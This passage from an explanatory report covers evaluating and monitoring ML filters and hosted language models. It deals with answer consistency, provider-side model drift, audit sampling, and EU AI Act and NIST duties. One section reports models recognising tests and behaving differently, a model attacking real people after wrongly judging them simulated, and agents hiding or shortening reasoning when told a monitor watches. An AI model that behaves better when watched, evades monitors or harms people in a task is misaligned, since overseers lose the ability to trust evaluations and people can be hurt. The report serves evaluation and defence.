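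The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. The table gives results for these five and for Claude Opus 5.5, at a high and a low setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers:

| Model | One try, high effort | All 16 right, high effort | One try, low effort | All 16 right, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
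| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 94.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 93.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 96.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 96.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 90.9% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 89.3% | 61.1% |

If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. At high effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.5% chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row, almost the same as its 97.8% for one try, so nearly all of its wrong answers were on questions that it failed every time. An evaluator would have learned very little from repeating a question that the model had answered correctly, but rewording the question could reveal a failure.

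These weak points are often very narrow. Each of the top 12 models failed on just one question in 61% to 85% of the families where it gave any wrong answer, and it answered the other three correctly every time. Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same wording. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. They got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 answers, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions together. The malware that evaded about 70 antivirus products showed a similar overlap between products.

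Nobody had designed these variants to defeat the tested models, and 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions. A model can therefore fail on ordinary inputs, and a test with one wording per task will miss many of these failures. An attacker who rewords a request until something works is searching the same range of wordings more persistently.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so the 14% shortfall isn't an estimate of how often these models fail in everyday use. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a filter that reads only text would probably be more consistent. A person working alone answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the leading models did on one try. The study didn't measure how consistent people are across 16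 answers.

Judging errors also have a larger effect on the stricter measure. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, and a second model reviewed those marked wrong. The second model flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct, or 0.3% of all answers. If a judge wrongly failed 0.3% of answers at random, even a perfect model would have at least one answer marked wrong in about 5% of families. The review didn't cover answers marked correct, so it doesn't show how often the judge passed wrong answers.

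### Drift when a provider hosts the model

A language model's inputs can drift when new people start using it or existing users find new uses for it. For example, a company that opens its customer-service assistant to doctors will get prompts full of terms that its filter has rarely processed. PIDS-Bench therefore includes 2,000 prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them harmless. Attack styles also change. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures the confidence of injection filters when they miss an attack of an unfamiliar type. This matters because active learning by uncertainty never sends confident misses to analysts.

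The model itself can also change while the inputs stay the same. Many operators rent a model from a provider and request it by name, and the provider can change which model that name refers to. During Kelly and colleagues' study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed its traffic to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers had to leave the older model out. Rando and colleagues point out that providers often don't report changes, which makes it hard to reproduce a test or to know which system was tested. An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composites fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Those versions are obsolete, but a customer who monitored only incoming prompts would still miss a change of this kind.

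An operator can look for drift with fixed probe prompts, which are questions with known answers that a program sends on a schedule. Suppose a model gets 15 of 500 probes wrong one week and 30 the next. Comparing the results probe by probe is more informative than comparing the two totals. If 20 probes went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, 25 changed in all. Had the model stayed the same, each of these would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and 20 or more would go from right to wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Random variation in the answers adds changes in both directions, which makes the comparison less sensitive but doesn't bias it.

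Repeating the probes and adding variants can reveal changes that single tries barely show. In the table above, reducing GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort lowered its accuracy on one try by 2.9 points but cut the chance of 16 correct answers by 18.1 points. A provider would cause a similar drop if it quietly lowered the default effort to save computing power. Gemini 4 Neon showed no clear change on either measure, so an operator can't assume that lower effort always hurts performance.

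Fixed probes, like any fixed set of attacks, cover only what their author thought of. They can also end up in a later model's training data, and that model may then answer them correctly without having improved at anything else. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 questions private to prevent this.

To monitor real prompts, an operator can convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detectors described earlier, such as maximum mean discrepancy or a classifier that separates old data from new, can then compare this week's embeddings with last month's. They should be good at detecting a new group of users, a new language or a new document format. Fomin's classifier could identify a prompt's source so reliably because the numbers inside a language model contain a lot of information about source and format. But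 a new source is often harmless, and attacks that make up 0.1% of prompts are as diluted as they were among files. Embeddings of prompts also can't reveal that the provider has changed the model, though embeddings of its answers might if users' requests have stayed about the same.

A hosted model used as the judge can also drift, so the measured attack success rate may change even when the tested model stays the same. The evaluator can check for this by keeping a set of old answers labeled by people and having the judge score them again at each evaluation.

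### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in testing than in deployment because its input includes clues about where it is running, whereas a malware filter gives the same verdict on a file in a laboratory as on a customer's computer. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated explicitly in its written reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

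A clean result can prove much less if the agent suspects it is being tested. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs with no harmful action. By the $3/n$ rule, its failure rate is below 0.3%. But if its reasoning mentioned a possible test in 960 of those runs, and if this makes it more careful, only the other 40 resemble ordinary use. Those 40 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%. This reading is pessimistic, since an agent can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. However, a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

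How far the test misleads depends on deployment as well. Let $r_{\text{test}}$ and $r_{\text{use}}$ be the shares of runs in which the model suspects a test, and let $f_{\text{yes}}$ and $f_{\text{no}}$ be its failure rates with and without that suspicion. If those two failure rates are the same in tests and in real use, then

$$f_{\text{use}} - f_{\text{test}} = (r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{use}})(f_{\text{no}} - f_{\text{yes}})$$

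Suppose the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs and 10% of real runs. It fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Its failure rate will then be 1.4% in testing but 9.1% in real use. Suspicion would cause no gap if it had no effect on behaviour or were equally common in both settings.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. In a test environment that offered a forbidden shortcut, peralice added one line to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a few days on this work, used one environment, and calls the result very tentative.

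*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially improved its results, while telling it a wrong purpose worsened them. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly.

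The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line also hinted at the test's purpose. If so, a test could make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in use, and evaluators should record what the model infers the test measures as well as whether it detects the test.

Bad behaviour is still informative when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence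 of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent in real use could do the same damage if it wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. With this tool, models considered that they might be in a test much less often than with the open-source framework it was built on. Evaluators can also learn more from real use, where operators commonly have one language model monitor another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor reads the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes while planning them, and tries to stop the agent before it does harm.

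The written reasoning that monitors read is becoming a less complete record. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so telling agents about a monitor can reduce the reasoning available to it.

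## How can a pipeline combine testing and monitoring, and what do the rules require?

A pipeline is a fixed sequence in which an operator tests a model, releases it, monitors it and repairs it, and adds each discovery to the next round of tests. Much of the difficulty is deciding who does what. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected open questions for NIST, the US standards institute, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Practitioners asked who should monitor a model, who has to fix the problems found, and how often to evaluate the model again. An operator can settle these questions before release by specifying what triggers each step and who makes the decisions.

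### The steps in order

This is one workable arrangement for the malware filter in the running example:

| Step | Trigger | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | A new model, threshold, feature or supplier | A release manager who didn't build the model |
| Trial without effect | The new version passes the tests | Release manager |
| Monitoring of inputs, outputs and labels | Release; runs continuously | On-call analyst, for each alarm |
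| Human inspection | An alarm, a complaint or the daily random draw | Lead analyst |
| Diagnosis | A confirmed miss, or a change that nobody can explain | Security lead, with the developers |
| Repair | A written diagnosis | Security lead for a temporary rule, release manager for a new model |
| Repeat of the tests | Every repair, and a set date each quarter | Release manager |

Pre-release tests should include a time-ordered test at the threshold the filter will use, every evasion found so far, and an adaptive attack with a fixed number of queries. The release manager should set the pass marks before seeing any results, because lowering them is tempting when a product is late.

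In the trial, the current filter still gives all the verdicts, while the new version scores the same files and only records its results. Suppose that each day the new version flags 400 files that the current one lets through, and lets through 200 that the current one flags. Analysts label 100 files from each group and find that 60 in the first group and 30 in the second are malicious. The new version would catch about 240 malicious files a day that the current one misses, and miss about 60 that it catches. Daily misses would fall from 500 to about 320, with about 20 more false alarms. Only 200 labels are needed because the files on which both versions agree don't affect the comparison.

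The trial can't reveal malware that both versions miss. It also can't show how attackers will respond, because they never receive the new version's verdicts. But it provides a baseline for monitoring, such as the normal range for the share of files flagged. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted such baselines, along with limits beyond which a deviation would trigger a review.

After release, drift detectors monitor the inputs. The operator can monitor the outputs by tracking the share of files flagged and how often the new and old model versions disagree. Labels come from complaints, later rescans and inspections, and many arrive late.

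### Why inspecting flagged files can't reveal misses

The example filter flags 10,490 files a day. If analysts inspected all of them, they would find the 990 false alarms but none of the 500 misses, which are among the 989,510 files the filter let through. They could calculate the filter's precision but not its detection rate. If the filter missed 5,000 files instead of 500, its detection rate would be 66% instead of 95%, but the flagged files could be the same.

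Random audits can find evading files that look ordinary, which analysts would miss by inspecting only the most drifted files. Analysts draw accepted files at random and examine each one thoroughly, whatever score the filter gave it. About 0.05% of accepted files are malicious, so 1,000 random audits a day will find one about every two days. Analysts would expect to find about 15 in 30 days, a count consistent with anything from about 280 to 820 malicious files accepted a day.

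That is too imprecise to detect small changes but good enough to detect a large attack. In the first section's example, a new malware family raised the daily misses from 500 to 3,350. The average number of misses found by audits would rise from 0.5 a day to 3.4. If the operator started a diagnosis whenever a day's audits found three or more misses, chance alone would trigger one about every two months. The new family would trigger one with a probability of 66% on the first day and 88% by the end of the second. In the filter's own verdicts, malware would have appeared to be getting rarer.

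A thousand audits is far more than the 80 files a day that an average company can label, so most audits have to be automatic. For example, the pipeline can run each file on an isolated machine and record what it does, leaving analysts to examine only the suspicious files. Malware that evades both the filter and this check goes uncounted. To reduce this problem, analysts can examine a small random sample of the cleared files. They can also rescan all audited files a month later, as EMBER2024 did.

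Audits also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, because on most days at least 999 of the 1,000 files are harmless. Rao and colleagues list privacy as a barrier to monitoring, and it matters more when the inputs are emails or conversations with a chatbot.

### Spending more audits where the risk is higher

An operator can find more misses by auditing risky files more often. Suppose that files from new senders, or with scores just below the threshold, make up 5% of accepted files but contain 300 of the 500 misses. If each file $i$ has a known chance $\pi_i$ of being audited, the operator can still estimate the total number of misses $M$ from the malicious files found:

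$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i\ \text{found malicious}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

With 800 audits for the risky group and 200 for the rest, each miss found in the risky group stands for about 62 files, and each one found in the rest stands for about 4,700. The table compares three ways to divide 1,000 daily audits:

| Division of audits | Misses found per day | Standard error of the estimated daily misses after 30 days |
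|---|---|---|
| Random across all accepted files | 0.5 | 128 |
| 800 risky, 200 other | 4.9 | 179 |
| 220 risky, 780 other | 1.5 | 101 |

The 800–200 division finds almost ten times as many misses as a purely random audit, but it estimates their total number less precisely, because a single miss found among the other files changes the estimate so much. The estimate is most precise when most audits go to the files that look safe. An operator therefore has to decide whether the audits are mainly for catching evasions or for measuring the miss rate.

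Risk weighting depends on the operator's judgment of what is risky, which an attacker can exploit by using old accounts and crafting files that score as confidently harmless. Suppose an attacker sends 3,000 evading files a day, all of which land in the group considered safe. With 200 audits in that group, analysts would take about a day and a half on average to find the first one, compared with about eight hours if all 1,000 audits were random. With no audits there, they would never find one. The operator should therefore keep some random audits in every group and make sure senders can't predict which files will be drawn.

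### Telling an attack from harmless drift

When an alarm goes off, the analyst's first job is to look for an ordinary explanation, such as a new compiler, a new customer or a holiday. Several signs point to an attack instead:

- The change comes from a few accounts, or from accounts that opened at about the same time.
- Newly accepted files closely resemble files that the filter recently blocked, as they would if somebody had edited a file until it passed.
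- The change affects the features that lower the score and leaves the others alone.
- It begins soon after the operator releases a new version or blocks an older trick.

None of these signs is conclusive. Suppose that 5% of past drift alarms came from attacks, and that near-copies of blocked files turn up in 60% of attacks and 2% of harmless changes. Finding such copies raises the probability of an attack to 61%, and finding none lowers it to about 2%.

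Labels are better evidence than any of these signs, but an attacker can hide among harmless changes. If a compiler update alters a third of all harmless files, analysts might label 300 random files with that change and find no malware. By the $3/n$ rule, up to 1% of that group could still be malicious, which is about 3,300 files a day. The analysts could be right about the compiler and still miss an attacker who had started using it. It helps to search the group for the signs above as well as sampling it at random.

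The new files should stay out of the training data until the diagnosis is complete. Waiting delays retraining by a few days if the change is harmless, but retraining immediately during an attack could train the model on files the attacker chose.

### Turning one evasion into many tests

A confirmed evasion calls for a quick repair, usually a fixed rule that blocks the known files within hours, and a longer investigation. An organization can let the security lead skip the trial for such a rule, as long as the rule has an expiry date and only blocks files. Rules that let files through are more dangerous, as Cylance's whitelist showed.

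The file that evaded the model should also become a test that every later version has to pass, because an update can undo a repair. Monthly retraining partly did this in experiments by McFadden and colleagues.

Blocking one evasive file barely hinders the attacker, because other files can get past the filter through the same blind spot. Analysts should first find out which alteration let the file through. Suppose the attacker packed a program, pasted in text from a game and renamed the program's functions. Analysts undo these changes one at a time, and the filter catches the file only when they remove the text. They can then try text from other programs, shorter passages, different positions in the file, and combinations with other packers. They should also search stored traffic for earlier files with the same alteration, since the one they found may not have been the first.

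Analysts should keep some kinds of variant out of retraining and use them only for testing. Suppose a filter is retrained on variants with text from games but not on variants with text from office programs. If it then catches 38 of 40 game variants but only 11 of 40 office variants, the repair is too narrow and the blind spot remains.

A collection of old evasions is a static test, no matter how large it grows. The release manager should report its results separately from those of the adaptive attack, so that a perfect score on known evasions doesn't hide a new weakness.

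### What practitioners told NIST

NIST published the report by Rao and colleagues in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report groups monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects on society.

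They list detecting drift as a barrier under the first category. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another barrier is the lack of high-quality "ground truth", the correct labels to compare outputs with.

The only barrier specific to security is detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself. Drift and attacks therefore fall into different categories, although attackers also cause drift. If a company gave each category to a separate team, one team could treat an attack as a data problem and the security team might never hear about it.

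Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices and validated methods for monitoring are still at an early stage. Drift detectors such as DDM date from 2004, but their report is mainly about generative AI, for which a correct answer is harder to define. They also acknowledge that useful research from other fields may be going unnoticed.

The report is good evidence that practitioners face these problems, but not of how common each one is. The workshop quotations come from notes, and the participants weren't a random sample. The report imposes no duties and doesn't recommend a particular drift test, audit rate or alarm threshold.

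### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties mainly on providers of high-risk systems. These include certain systems for hiring and law enforcement (Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The Act sets no obligations for minimal-risk systems, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Many of the filters in the earlier sections probably aren't high-risk, because Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, and under recital 55, components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

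*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Paragraph 5 covers attacks and requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to "adversarial examples or model evasion".

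Article 15 does not specify an attack, a number of queries or a maximum attack success rate. Instead, it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against predefined metrics and thresholds, but providers choose these themselves.

Article 15 also requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its accuracy under attack. Some of the malware detectors that Ponte and colleagues tested did well on ordinary tests but failed almost completely under attack. The provider of a high-risk system with similar results would have to declare the ordinary test score but not the score under attack, even though the latter would make it hard to argue that the system met paragraph 5.

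*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares these provisions with machine-learning research and finds shortcomings in the provisions. It distinguishes failures caused by an adversary from failures caused by natural changes in the data. An operator who can't yet tell which kind of failure they face has to prepare to comply with both paragraphs.

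Under the European Commission's *Article 72* page, a provider has to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risk. The monitoring system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout the AI system's lifetime, and the monitoring plan forms part of the technical documentation. Waiting for complaints would hardly count as active collection, but the article doesn't require random audits or name a drift test, a metric or a frequency. One purpose stated in the European Commission's *Recital 155* is to let providers take corrective action in good time.

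### The dates after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 now applies to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to those in Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The date for Article 72 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 for products under part of Annex I. But a Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) explains that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect before then. The presentation concerned the proposal, but the final law postpones the same sections, so in practice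 providers don't have to follow Article 72 before December 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the related duty to report serious incidents.

The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems have to comply.

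Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could discourage repairs, because a provider who redesigns an old model to close a blind spot could bring it under the Act. It is unclear from the amendment whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change. According to the Commission's answers, a substantial modification to a high-risk system that already has to comply may require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one.

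### Other duties and advice

The Act is more explicit about testing the most capable general-purpose AI models, those with "systemic risk". Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to conduct and document adversarial testing. It refers to standardised methods that reflect the state of the art but doesn't set a pass mark either.

In the United States, a government memorandum, M-25-21, includes continuous-monitoring requirements for federal agencies, according to Rao and colleagues. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the maker of a medical device that contains software and can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for monitoring and addressing security vulnerabilities after the device is on sale. The section doesn't mention drift or set a limit on evasion.

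Another section, 515C, lets a maker get advance approval for planned changes, such as retraining a model, and then make them without a new application each time. The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the maker will test them, which results will count as acceptable, and what could go wrong. The guidance isn't binding, and the maker proposes the thresholds. But the agency reviews them before the maker has any results, so the maker can't lower them to fit disappointing results. An operator who isn't subject to any such rule can do something similar by having somebody outside the development team approve the thresholds before testing.

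Other documents only offer advice. NIST's voluntary taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives evaluators a shared vocabulary for describing a threat model and discusses defences such as adversarial training and randomised smoothing, along with their limits. *Article 15*, a compliance aid from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests evidence that a provider could collect, including a record that it has completed robustness test reports. This record is a yes-or-no item, so a provider could tick it after a weak test.

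The EU's harmonised standards may eventually be more specific, but they are voluntary. According to the Commission's presentation, providers can meet their obligations without them.
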